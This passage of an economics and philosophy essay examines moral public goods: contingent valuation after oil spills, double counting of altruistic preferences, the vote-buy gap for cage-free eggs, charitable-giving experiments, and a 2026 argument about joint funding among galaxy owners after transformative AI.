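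Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took the criticisms seriously. They found it hard to see how anyone could put a substantial value on the first 2,000 birds and none on the next 198,000. But they noted that the questionnaire may have made both losses sound trivial by describing 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". They also pointed out that a household willing to pay even $5 to prevent each of the many possible kinds of environmental damage could soon spend much of its income.

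Evidence also suggested that people promise more than they give. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group for cash on the spot. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, although those who gave cash donated about as much as the others had promised.

The panel still judged that a careful survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It recommended long in-person interviews, a vote on a stated tax, reminders of other uses for the money, and cautious choices throughout. The Alaska survey had already done most of this. But the panel also said it would consider a survey unreliable if the answers didn't vary adequately with the scale of the damage, and the Alaska survey had described only one spill. Carson and his colleagues pointed out that respondents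 who expected worse damage offered more, and those who doubted the plan would work offered less. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly chosen groups, because people who expect worse damage may already care more about nature.

A later survey did make that comparison, after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig spilled about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*, Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017) told some respondents about damage to marshes, birds and beach trips, and told the rest about those injuries plus harm to dolphins, corals, turtles and other animals. Households would pay an average of $136 to prevent the smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger one. The larger figure implied a national total of $17.2 billion, but it was only an eighth higher than the smaller one.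 It is hard to say whether that increase is large enough, because nobody has an independent measure of how much worse the extra injuries were.

### When concern for others counts twice

Even if a survey showed exactly what each person would pay, adding up the answers could give the wrong result. Paul Milgrom explained why in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), and Theodore Bergstrom worked out a more general version of the argument in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006).

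Suppose Anna and Ben could build a park for £100. Ben would use it and values it at £80. Anna would not use it, but she cares about Ben's welfare as he sees it, and values each pound's worth of benefit to him at 50p. She would pay £40 for him to have the park. Together they value it at £120, so it seems worth building.

But if Anna paid the whole £100, she could instead have given Ben £80 in cash, leaving him just as well off and herself £20 richer. If she paid £40 and Ben paid £60, he would come out £20 ahead, which she could have achieved by giving him £20. However they split the bill, they can do better without the park, because it costs £20 more than it is worth to Ben. Anna's concern for Ben is real, but it is a reason to make him better off by whatever means, and cash is cheaper. Adding her £40 to his £80 therefore counts the same benefit twice.

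This fails if Anna cares about how Ben lives. Suppose she wants him to get some fresh air, and would pay £40 for him to use the park but nothing for him to have more money. Giving him cash is then no longer a substitute for the park. If Anna pays £30 and Ben pays £70, each ends up £10 better off, so they should build the park. Economists call this kind of concern paternalistic, and Ben's own valuation of the park doesn't already include it.

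The double-counting objection also fails if Anna wants sea otters to survive in the Sound for their own sake, because her £40 then doesn't include anyone else's valuation. But if she wants them there for tourists to enjoy, and the tourists' own valuations are already in the sum, her £40 counts their enjoyment again. A single dollar figure doesn't separate these motives, and Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* mentions both kinds among people who never visit: a wish to preserve nature for future generations to enjoy, and a simple sense of stewardship.

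Even when Anna cares only about Ben's welfare, her concern may count as a benefit if she has no way to give him cash. This matters for the refuges Shulman and Thornley discussed, since money can't compensate people who will never be born because nobody built a refuge. The argument also doesn't undermine the kingdom example, because there the nobles want the transfer of money itself. Their concern for the peasants is a good reason to tax themselves, but not to spend the proceeds on parks that cost more than they are worth to the peasants.

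### Wishes about other people's lives

The double-counting argument allows us to count some of the wishes that philosophers most want to exclude. It allows us to count Anna's wish that Ben get some fresh air, but it would also allow us to count a wish that he give up his religion.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone will have or do, from external preferences, which are about what other people will have or do. He thought that adding up everyone's preferences appeals to us because it seems to treat people as equals, with each person counting once. But if the total includes external preferences, what a person gets depends partly on how much others like or respect him. A racist's wishes would then count against a black applicant to law school. Kind wishes can also give some people extra weight. If a town must choose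 between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' preferences count for more, which Dworkin also regarded as a form of double counting.

The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy. By 1988 he wanted to exclude all preferences about other people, partly because a person with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more than a person with few. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a drug, and each would gain 100 from it. If the first has ten friends who would each gain 5 from her recovery, and the second has no friends, the first gets the drug because the total gain is 150 rather than 100.

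Derek Parfit gave a different reason for doubt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a stranger who is ill, hope she recovers, and never hear of her again. Years later she is cured. Your wish has come true, but it is hard to believe that your own life has gone better. The same seems true of someone in Ohio who hopes the seabirds of Alaska will recover, then forgets about them. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) helps explain this by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy if another person's suffering upsets you, so ending it benefits you. You act from commitment if you merely think the suffering is wrong and do something about it, which may leave you worse off. When people vote for a $30 tax out of commitment, the $30 measures what they would sacrifice, which may be quite different from what they would gain.

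H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that counting a non-swimmer's support for the pool counts him once, like everyone else, while ignoring it means not counting him at all. Leaving out external preferences would also give a strange account of the kingdom, because the peasants' gains would still count but a tax that every noble wanted would appear as a pure loss to the nobles.

Harsanyi's earlier position avoids this by excluding malice and keeping kindness. But someone must then decide which wishes are malicious, and economists usually hope to add up preferences without judging them. Binder (2020), in *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, accepts both surveys and cost-benefit analysis but still argues that including existence value inevitably makes the analysis less objective. Leaving it out also involves a judgement, since the analysis then treats the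 loss of a remote and unvisited place as costing almost nothing.

My own wish and the good I wish for are different things, and much of the dispute comes from running them together.

### Three senses of "count"

A moral good may count because people want it, which was Krutilla's view. The harm from a spill then depends on how many people care and how much. If nobody had cared about the birds, their deaths would have counted as no harm beyond the loss to people who used the Sound. On this view, surveys are the right tool if they work, and double counting is a real danger.

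A moral good may also count because it is good whether or not anyone wants it. Banzhaf recounts that John Muir, who campaigned to preserve Yosemite, answered a question about what rattlesnakes are good for by saying that they are "good for themselves". Someone who agrees with Muir, and believes there are facts about value that people can get right or wrong, would take the $2.8 billion as a measure only of how strongly Americans felt, and would think the spill just as bad if they had felt nothing. On this view, everyone could get what they wanted and still miss much of what was worth having.

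Finally, people may value a moral good because giving to it expresses something worthwhile, such as respect for nature. It then makes some sense to offer the same $80 for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, because the respect is the same. Bishop (2018) notes that economists still disagree about whether to include values that come from warm glow. Like warm glow, the wish to express respect doesn't create the problem that joint funding is meant to solve. A compulsory tax may do little for someone who wants to express respect, though voting for the tax might do more.

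## Cage-free eggs, ballots and donation experiments: do people give to create a good or to express concern?

In November 2008, about 63 percent of California's voters approved a ban on the small cages in which most laying hens lived. Shops already sold cage-free eggs, but these made up only 5 to 10 percent of the eggs Californians bought, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* In 2018, almost four years after the ban took effect, a similar majority voted for Proposition 12, which also bans the sale in California of eggs from caged hens, even if the hens live in another state. Yet cage-free eggs made up only 14 percent of the state's consumption, according to retail scanner data reported in NC State Economist (2022).

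Economists call this the vote-buy gap. Christiano's nobles have the same gap, since they vote for a tax to help the peasants but give nothing on their own. If Californians resemble them, cage-free farming is a moral public good that people will pay for once everyone has to. But people may also have voted for the ban because it was an almost free way to express concern for hens, or because they didn't know which eggs they were buying.

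Proposition 12's egg rules took full effect in 2022. The law also covers pork and veal, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge from pork producers, who objected that California was regulating farms in other states. In July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, arguing that federal egg inspection law overrides them.

### One hen or forty million

A simple calculation illustrates the public goods explanation. Around the time of the first vote, cage-free eggs cost about $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a premium of 56 percent, according to an estimate that Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite. The average Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, so switching would cost about $25 a year. One hen lays roughly that many eggs in a year, so a shopper who switches gets about one hen out of a cage. A ban costs that shopper the same amount but gets about 40 million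 hens out.

Someone who cares only about results will therefore switch on their own only if freeing one hen is worth $25 a year to them, but will vote for the ban if freeing all 40 million is worth that much. Many people could easily fall between the two thresholds, and they would vote for the ban and keep buying the cheaper eggs without being inconsistent.

We can also estimate how many people must have voted to ban the eggs they bought. Suppose that the same people vote and shop, that 10 percent of them buy only cage-free eggs, and that all of those people voted for the 2008 ban. The other 53 percentage points of the yes vote then came from the 90 percent who bought eggs from caged hens, so about 59 percent of those buyers voted for the ban. The real figure could be lower if many yes voters never bought eggs, but there can't be many such people, since WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased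 cost of cage-free eggs?* cites industry research in which 94 percent of US households bought eggs.

### When a vote costs almost nothing

Gordon Tullock, in *The charity of the uncharitable* (1971, reprinted 1983), gave a less flattering explanation for gaps of this kind. A person who gives $25 to charity is certain to lose $25. A vote for a measure that would cost the voter $25 causes that loss only if it decides the result. If the chance of that is one in a million, the vote's expected cost is 0.0025 cents. A voter who gets even a penny's worth of satisfaction from voting kindly will then vote yes, though they might vote no if the decision were theirs alone.

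Economists call it expressive voting when people vote to express a view rather than to change the result. In *Expressive Political Behaviour*, Hamlin and Jennings (2009) contrast doing something to bring about a result with doing it for its own sake. Their example is someone who writes to a newspaper to complain about a local problem, knowing that the letter won't change anything. They treat expression as one of several things a person weighs, and expect it to matter most where people give up least by expressing themselves, as in a large election.

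If Tullock is right, a majority could pass a law that most of its members would have rejected if each had decided alone. An article on Mises Wire, a free-market site, uses this point against the idea that taxes let people give what they really want to give. The objection also applies to Christiano's argument because, if it holds, votes for a tax don't show that people would rather have the good than the money.

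The ballot results don't show that voters were only expressing concern, either. A small chance of deciding the election shrinks the expected benefit and the expected cost of a vote by the same proportion. If freeing the hens is worth $30 a year to someone and costs them $25, they should vote yes whether their chance of deciding the result is one in two or one in a million. Sincere and merely expressive voters look the same in a large election, so to tell them apart, researchers have to vary the chance that a vote will matter.

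In *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009), Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni argued that the option voters see as morally better should do better in large elections than in small ones, partly because people with strong moral feelings are the ones who still vote when their votes hardly matter. They ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between their own financial interest and a more ethical option, and the results were consistent with this argument.

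### An experiment with cookies

In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) tested all of these explanations with real food and money. Participants first chose between a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. Each group then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for all its members. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

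About 80 percent of the people who had chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it. The researchers could compare each person's purchase with their vote, so the gap can't be due to shoppers and voters being different people.

Ignorance explained at most part of the gap between votes and purchases. Among participants who were clearly told which eggs were in which cookie, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases, as Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* The published paper finds "qualified support" for ignorance as a cause. An earlier thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any of the explanations it tested.

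The researchers also varied group size, and the gap was wider in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty. Both the public goods explanation and expressive voting predict the opposite, the first because the ban covers more cookies in a larger group, and the second because each vote there is less likely to decide the result.

This is only weak evidence against the public goods explanation. A cookie contains a small part of an egg, so even fifty cookies make almost no difference to any hen, and someone who cared about hens had little reason to treat the two groups differently. The result is harder to reconcile with Tullock's explanation. If the other four members of a group of five are each equally likely to vote either way, they will split evenly 37.5 percent of the time, and the fifth vote will decide the outcome. In a group of about fifty, the figure is around 11 percent. People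 in the small groups therefore had a substantial chance of deciding the outcome, and they still voted to ban the cookie they had just chosen.

But not all of them paid for the alternative. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22 and 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought none after it. Unlike a noble who votes for a tax and then has to pay it, someone who votes for a ban can avoid the higher price by buying something else. Lusk credits a co-author, Glynn Tonsor, with calling the California law an unfunded mandate, because voters made farmers adopt expensive methods that shoppers had not been willing to pay for.

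Paul and his colleagues were left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they vote, thinking as citizens, than when they shop, thinking as consumers. They admitted that this explanation was not very satisfying, and it nearly restates the gap between votes and purchases.

### Warm glow and the gifts of others

Donors give up real money, so their behaviour should reveal more than a vote. But a donor may want the charity to achieve more, or may just want the warm glow. In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed a model with both motives. One common version of it gives a donor's welfare as

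U = (1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*

Here *x* is the money she keeps, *G* is the total the charity receives from everyone, and *g* is her own gift. The weight α measures how much she cares about the result, and β measures her warm glow.

Suppose a donor has $46 and others have given the charity $4. She cares only about the result, with α at 0.6 and β at zero. She wants the charity to have 60 percent of the combined $50, which is $30, so she gives $26. If the government instead takes $6 from her first and passes it to the charity, she has $40 and the charity has $10. She still wants it to have $30, so she gives $20. Her gift falls by exactly the amount of the tax, which economists call complete crowding out.

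A donor who cares only about warm glow ignores what the charity gets from others, but the tax still leaves her with less money. If she always gives 80 percent of what she has, the $6 tax lowers her gift from $36.80 to $32, a drop equal to 80 percent of the tax. A donor with both motives can respond by the same amount, so a single measurement of crowding out can't tell the two kinds of donor apart.

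Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, avoided this problem by measuring crowding out at two levels of funding for the charity. If donors have both motives, crowding out should weaken as the charity receives more, because each extra dollar does less good but gives the donor the same warm glow.

Researchers paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The student received $40 or $46 and could give any part of it to buy books for the child. A foundation also gave an amount that was fixed for each decision, and nobody else would buy the child any books. Each student made six decisions, across which the foundation's amount varied, and the researchers carried out one at random. On average, students gave $20.82.

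| Foundation's gift rises | Fall in student's gift per extra dollar, if the student has a dollar less | Fall in student's gift per extra dollar, if the student's own money stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| from $4 to $10 | 97 cents | 64 cents |
| from $28 to $34 | 82 cents | 42 cents |

The right-hand column is the clearest evidence that the students cared about the books. Someone giving only for warm glow would have ignored the foundation's gift when their own money stayed the same. The decline between the rows, from 97 to 82 cents, was only marginally significant, but it suggests that warm glow also played some part.

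When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted Andreoni's model to each student, 37 of the 85 seemed to care only about the result, 33 had both motives and 8 gave only for warm glow. They couldn't classify the other 7, nearly all of whom had given everything or nothing each time. For the average student, the weight on warm glow was 0.021, compared with 0.594 on the result.

This seems to support the theory of moral public goods, which depends on people caring about what their money creates. But the students were in an unusual position, because no one else would help if they didn't. They were like the noble in Christiano's variation who cares only about the peasants on his own land and gives generously without a tax.

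With the average weights, the model predicts that a student with $40 would give about $23 to a child who had $4 from the foundation. It predicts that the same student would give about $2, all of it for the warm glow, to a charity so large that the gift made no noticeable difference. The $2 is only illustrative, because the prediction extrapolates well beyond the amounts in the experiment. But it shows why gifts to large charities are such a poor measure of how much donors care about the cause. Someone who would gladly pay a large share of a joint effort and someone who only wants to feel generous may both send a few dollars.

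### Does it matter how much a gift achieves?

A donor who wants results should be more willing to give when each dollar achieves more. Karlan and List (2007) tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* by sending letters in August 2005 to 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil liberties charity. A third received an ordinary appeal. The others read that another member would match each dollar they gave with one, two or three dollars.

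| Offer | Share who gave | Given per letter | Charity's income per letter, with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Taken together, the matching offers raised donations by 19 percent, not counting the match itself. But a more generous match did not raise donations further. A dollar given at 3:1 brought the charity twice as much as a dollar given at 1:1, yet donors gave 94 cents per letter at both rates.

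Karlan and List compare their result to surveys in which people offered about $80 whether the goal was to save 2,000 birds or 200,000. They knew of no earlier test of this kind that had used real money, so critics could reply that people answer carelessly when they don't have to pay. That objection doesn't apply to their experiment, because the donors gave real money. In a later experiment with nearly 20,000 past donors, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small matches and charitable giving*, again found that larger matches were not necessarily better.

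The flat response has other possible explanations. Donors may have suspected that the matching member would pay the full sum anyway, so that their dollar achieved no more than usual. Someone who sets aside a fixed share of income for a cause would also give the same at every ratio, however much they cared about the result. And the match raised donations by 55 percent in states that George W. Bush had won in 2004 but hardly at all in the others. Still, if many people had been close to giving and were weighing what their dollar would do, doubling its effect should have persuaded more of them.

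A match may work because it shows that someone else is contributing. This would fit the table, where having a match matters but its size doesn't.

### Giving more when others do

In Andreoni's model, donors who care about the result give less when others give more, and the students buying books did so. But the public radio donors in Shang and Croson's experiment gave more after hearing about another person's large gift. Laboratory games suggest that giving more when others do is common.

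In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token put into a common fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token given, while the group as a whole received 1.6. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more as the others gave more, and about 30 percent would give nothing no matter what the others did.

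Economists call people in the first group conditional cooperators. Fairness explains why they match what others give. Greed or concern for the group's total would not lead them to do so, because a token contributed to the fund in this game does the same amount of good however much the others give. The difference from the book experiment makes sense, because the foundation's money there met part of the child's need, and the foundation was not a fellow student doing its share.

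Conditional cooperation is encouraging for joint funding because people who won't give alone may give as part of a group. But it is also fragile, because most conditional cooperators in the game offered somewhat less than the others' average. If each person gives slightly less than the others gave in the previous round, contributions shrink with each round.

Surveys suggest that many people are willing to join such efforts. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of others in their country would. People who gave higher guesses were also more willing to contribute themselves. Conditional cooperation predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because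 people assume that others think as they do.

Wei Dai asks why people who care about global poverty don't press their governments to act together. Part of the answer may be that they believe too few of their fellow citizens would join them. In surveys published in 2025, Adrien Fabre and colleagues asked about a worldwide carbon price that would fund an equal payment to every adult on Earth. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it, even though it would cost the typical person in a rich country money.

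To check whether people were only trying to look good, the researchers gave some respondents a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, so that nobody could tell whether any one person supported the global scheme. Support was about as high as when they asked directly. But this rules out only a wish to impress the interviewer. People can enjoy thinking of themselves as generous even when nobody else knows their answer, and answering a survey requires no more sacrifice than voting does.

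### Acting as you would want others to act

In *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, published in November 2026, Fosgerau and Weibull model a shopper who decides what is right by asking what would happen if some share of other people followed the same rule as she does, much as Kant recommended. She doesn't expect them to follow it. Her motive is distinct from both warm glow and concern for the effect of her own purchase. The share, κ, measures how moral she is, from 0 for a selfish shopper to 1 for a strict Kantian. It averaged 0.13 in laboratory studies that they cite.

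In a large population, a shopper buys a harmful product only if her gain exceeds κ times the total harm it does to everyone. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more a dozen, and caging the hens that lay a dozen eggs causes everyone in the state a combined $3 of distress. A shopper of average morality counts that harm as 39 cents, which is less than the dollar she saves, so she buys the cheaper eggs. But she votes for a ban, because for each dozen she buys, it would cost her $1 and spare her about $3 of distress as others stopped buying caged eggs too. She would make the same two choices for any harm between $1 and about $7.70 a dozen.

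The model thus produces a vote-buy gap from one stable set of preferences, even when a person is well informed and not merely expressing herself. But it counts the hens' suffering only to the extent that it distresses people, which is close to Krutilla's view that nature matters economically because people care about it.

Fosgerau and Weibull's theory also makes a prediction that could distinguish this motive from warm glow. Suppose the state taxed eggs from caged hens by the full amount of the harm and returned the money equally to everyone. A moral shopper who knew this would buy like a selfish one, because the refunded tax from each purchase would offset the harm to other people. A shopper who enjoys the act of choosing cage-free eggs would enjoy it as much as before. Fosgerau and Weibull present no new data on shoppers, and they note that many people in Canada and Switzerland didn't know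 they were getting carbon tax money back. If people didn't know about the egg tax refund, the two kinds of shopper would be hard to tell apart.

A Kantian shopper also differs from a conditional cooperator because she follows her rule whatever other people actually do. Both would support joint funding, but a group of Kantians would need less reassurance that others would contribute.

The case for moral public goods depends on people accepting a shared cost, and the evidence that they do is fairly good. People in groups of five voted to ban the cheaper cookie when their votes had a real chance of mattering, and about half of the players in the token game would give more if others did. The case also depends on people wanting to pay more when the joint effort achieves more. The best evidence that they do comes from students who could each see one child's need and knew that nobody else would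 meet it. Among donors to a large charity, doubling what a dollar achieved made no difference to their giving. Many of the people who would vote for a $25 tax to free 40 million hens might vote as readily for one that freed a thousand.

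## A million owners of galaxies: the 2026 argument about the future after AI

Cage-free eggs cost a Californian about $25 a year, and most other moral public goods that people have voted on or given to have cost them similarly modest sums. Far more may be at stake after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect that once AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes this prospect seriously could plausibly expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. People as rich as Moorhouse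 and MacAskill imagine would soon run out of ways to spend money on their own comfort, and some might decide what to do with whole galaxies.

A lot could depend on what the owners choose. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2 percent of the best future's value, because survival would be 20 percentage points more likely and a surviving future is worth a tenth of the best. Raising every surviving future to the best feasible level would add 72 percent. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views. He still gives the two kinds of work roughly equal priority, because he is less sure that anyone knows how to improve a future in which we survive.

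Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth alone may not make people generous, because selfish wants may never run out. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or ever more shrines to his own image, or a larger galactic art installation than his rival's. Moorhouse and MacAskill do accept part of the more hopeful argument that spending on food and housing has steeply diminishing returns, while moral goals can absorb almost any amount, so a person with even a weak wish to do good would eventually spend nearly everything on it. Today's billionaires offer little support for that prediction. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion or so would earn at a 5 percent return.

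Joint funding might succeed where wealth alone fails, because it could work even on people who stay mostly selfish however rich they become.

### A galaxy each

Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor made this argument in February 2026 in Forethought's paper on moral public goods. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either self-sims, which are simulations of the owner, or consensium, their name for whatever best satisfies the values that people share, perhaps civilizations of happy, flourishing people. Each owner values self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium and cares almost nothing for other people's self-sims. The owners' preferences are linear, so a hundredth galaxy of either good would be worth as much to them as the first.

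The argument doesn't depend on self-sims, which may seem an odd thing to want. It works as long as each owner strongly wants something that nobody else cares about. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that statues of oneself would work equally well.

If a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each owner, a galaxy of one's own self-sims is worth 1,000. An owner deciding alone will choose self-sims, because giving them up would add only one galaxy of consensium. If everyone does this, each ends up with 1,000. If they all agree to make consensium instead, there will be a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000,000 to each owner. Each is then a thousand times better off, although they are all as selfish as before.

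She could do better still by free-riding. If she makes self-sims while everyone else keeps the agreement, she gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, about 0.1 percent more than if she keeps it too. So the owners need a government that can tax them, or some contract that prevents free-riding.

Christiano's nobles were in a similar position, but they wanted a tax of only 45 percent, because each extra dollar helped the peasants less as the peasants grew richer. The galaxy owners value each extra unit of consensium as much as the last, so when they act together, they go from spending nothing on it to spending everything.

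As a result, how selfish the owners are hardly affects the outcome. They would all vote to make consensium whether they valued self-sims ten times as much or 100,000 times as much, though the more altruistic owners would end up 100,000 times better off and the more selfish ones only ten times. The outcome changes only if the ratio passes a million, the number of owners, and then they make no consensium at all. Forethought concludes that what people's shared values are may matter more than how much weight people give them.

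The owners need to have both shared and conflicting values. If they all wanted the same thing most, they would make it without any agreement, and if they had no values in common, they would have nothing to fund together. But even if only 100,000 of the million owners cared about consensium, they could make an agreement among themselves and each be a hundred times better off. Many goods also fall between the two extremes, such as societies of people who share one's nationality, culture or ideology.

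### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

The main model in the Forethought paper adds a third kind of good, called basics, which covers food, shelter and personal luxuries. Each person's welfare is

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here *x* is what the person spends on basics, *y* is what they spend on self-sims, and *g* is what everyone spends in total on consensium. Basics have diminishing returns, while the other two goods have linear returns. A dollar of self-sims is worth 5 billion times as much to a person as a dollar of consensium. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion in all, and each good costs $1 per unit. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor chose these numbers only as an illustration.

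To find out how people will spend their money, we compare what the next dollar is worth to them in each use. For basics this is 1/(2√*x*), which falls as they spend more. It is 0.05 when they have spent $100 and 0.025 when they have spent $400. A dollar spent on self-sims is always worth 0.025.

Suppose one ruler owns everything. He spends $400 on basics, at which point another dollar of them is worth no more to him than a dollar of self-sims. He spends the rest of the $100 trillion on self-sims and nothing on consensium, since a dollar of consensium is worth only 0.000000000005 to him.

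If the money is instead divided equally among 10 billion people who don't coordinate, each has $10,000. They make the same comparison as the ruler, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims. Altogether they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on self-sims and nothing on consensium.

Now suppose they decide together, so that whenever one person pays a dollar, everyone does. Each dollar a person gives up now buys $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person. This is twice as much as a dollar of self-sims, so they stop buying self-sims. It is also more than they were getting from each of the last $300 they spent on basics, so they cut that spending by $300, to $100. Each person puts the remaining $9,900 towards consensium, for a total of $99 trillion.

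| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium | Welfare of each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Toby Ord suggested thinking of this as a discount. Each person gets $10 billion of consensium for a dollar, which is 99.99999999 percent off.

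Samuelson's condition gives the same answer. When people are buying self-sims, each would give up only a fifty-millionth of a cent for another dollar of consensium. But 10 billion people would together give up $2 for it, and it costs $1, so they should buy more. The total equals the cost when each person's basics are down to $100.

The people in this model vote for what is in effect a 99 percent tax, far above the 30 to 70 percent that Christiano thought his argument supported. Yet each person gains much less than in the galaxy example. Their welfare rises from 260 to 505, which is less than double, because the population is only twice the 5 billion needed to make consensium worth buying. A smaller population with the same preferences would spend nothing on it.

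The model also assumes that everyone is equally rich and values the same consensium equally, and that nobody cares whether others have enough to eat. The last assumption excludes the concern behind the kingdom example. If people cared about one another's basics, the ruler might spend some of his trillions on his subjects, and voters might hesitate to cut everyone's basics by three-quarters.

### Why two rival views gain less from trade

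Paying for consensium together is a form of moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines as an exchange after which each side thinks that the world is a better place or that its moral obligations are better satisfied. Most examples involve people who want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter in return, both think the world has improved.

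To show how much trades like this could achieve, Forethought considers two galaxy owners with linear preferences, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. Without trade, the first would fill a galaxy with bliss and the second would fill one with perfectly free people. They might instead find a way of life that is almost as blissful and almost as free as possible, and build it in both galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. Even if both owners considered the result 99.999 percent as good as their own ideal, each would get 1.99998 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1, so trade cannot quite double what they have.

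A hundredfold gain would require at least a hundred owners and a way of life nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and such a way of life probably doesn't exist. Some pairs of owners couldn't even get close to a twofold gain. If two people both care most about worship but believe in different gods, they can't build anything that serves both. Either might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist, even though their values look less alike.

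The number of people matters as well as the kind of good. Two galaxy owners would gain nothing by making consensium together, because two galaxies of it would be worth 2 to each of them, compared with 1,000 from their own self-sims. In general, if *N* owners all make the same thing, and each thinks it is a fraction *f* as good as their own favourite, each gets *Nf* times the value they would have had alone. Two owners can gain much only if *f* is close to 1, while a million owners would each be a thousand times better off even if *f* were a thousandth. Something that a million people value slightly is probably much easier to find than something that a hundred rival groups each consider nearly perfect.

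Ordinary moral trade can work much better when preferences are not linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people would be almost fully satisfied with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If the majority had linear preferences, they would want the other galaxies too. The two groups might still be able to trade if one cared more about getting resources early or having galaxies close to home, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that groups without such preferences would gain much.

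### Will people have linear preferences?

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think linear preferences are plausible, partly because people will be so rich. In their main model, a person acting alone spends $400 on basics whether they have $10,000 or $10 million, which is 4 percent of the smaller sum and 0.004 percent of the larger. So if rich people have any linear preferences, those will determine how they spend most of their money.

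People with linear preferences may also come to own more. Suppose one person owns a nearby galaxy that is certainly empty, and another has a claim to three distant galaxies, with a 50 percent chance that aliens already occupy all three. If the first person's welfare rises with the square root of the number of galaxies she owns, she will prefer the nearby one, since √1 = 1 and half of √3 is about 0.87. Someone with linear preferences will prefer the distant ones, which are worth 1.5 galaxies on average. The first person would therefore willingly sell risky claims and buy safe ones. After many such trades, Forethought expects people with linear preferences to control most resources.

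Another reason comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. Suppose the value of a population were the square root of the number of happy people in it. Creating 100 happy people would then be worth 10 in an empty universe, but only about 0.5 in a universe that already had 10,000. To know how much good we were doing, we would have to know how many people lived in distant galaxies and how many had lived in the past. Philosophers call a view separable if it doesn't require this information. According to a result Forethought cites from Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory*, the only views that meet some standard technical conditions and are separable in space and time are those on which value is proportional to population size at a given level of wellbeing.

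Even someone who rejects separability may act as if their preferences were linear. The good that people from Earth can do may be a very small part of all the good in the universe, and a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. For example, under the square-root view, adding 100 happy people to a universe that already contains a million is almost exactly 100 times as valuable as adding one.

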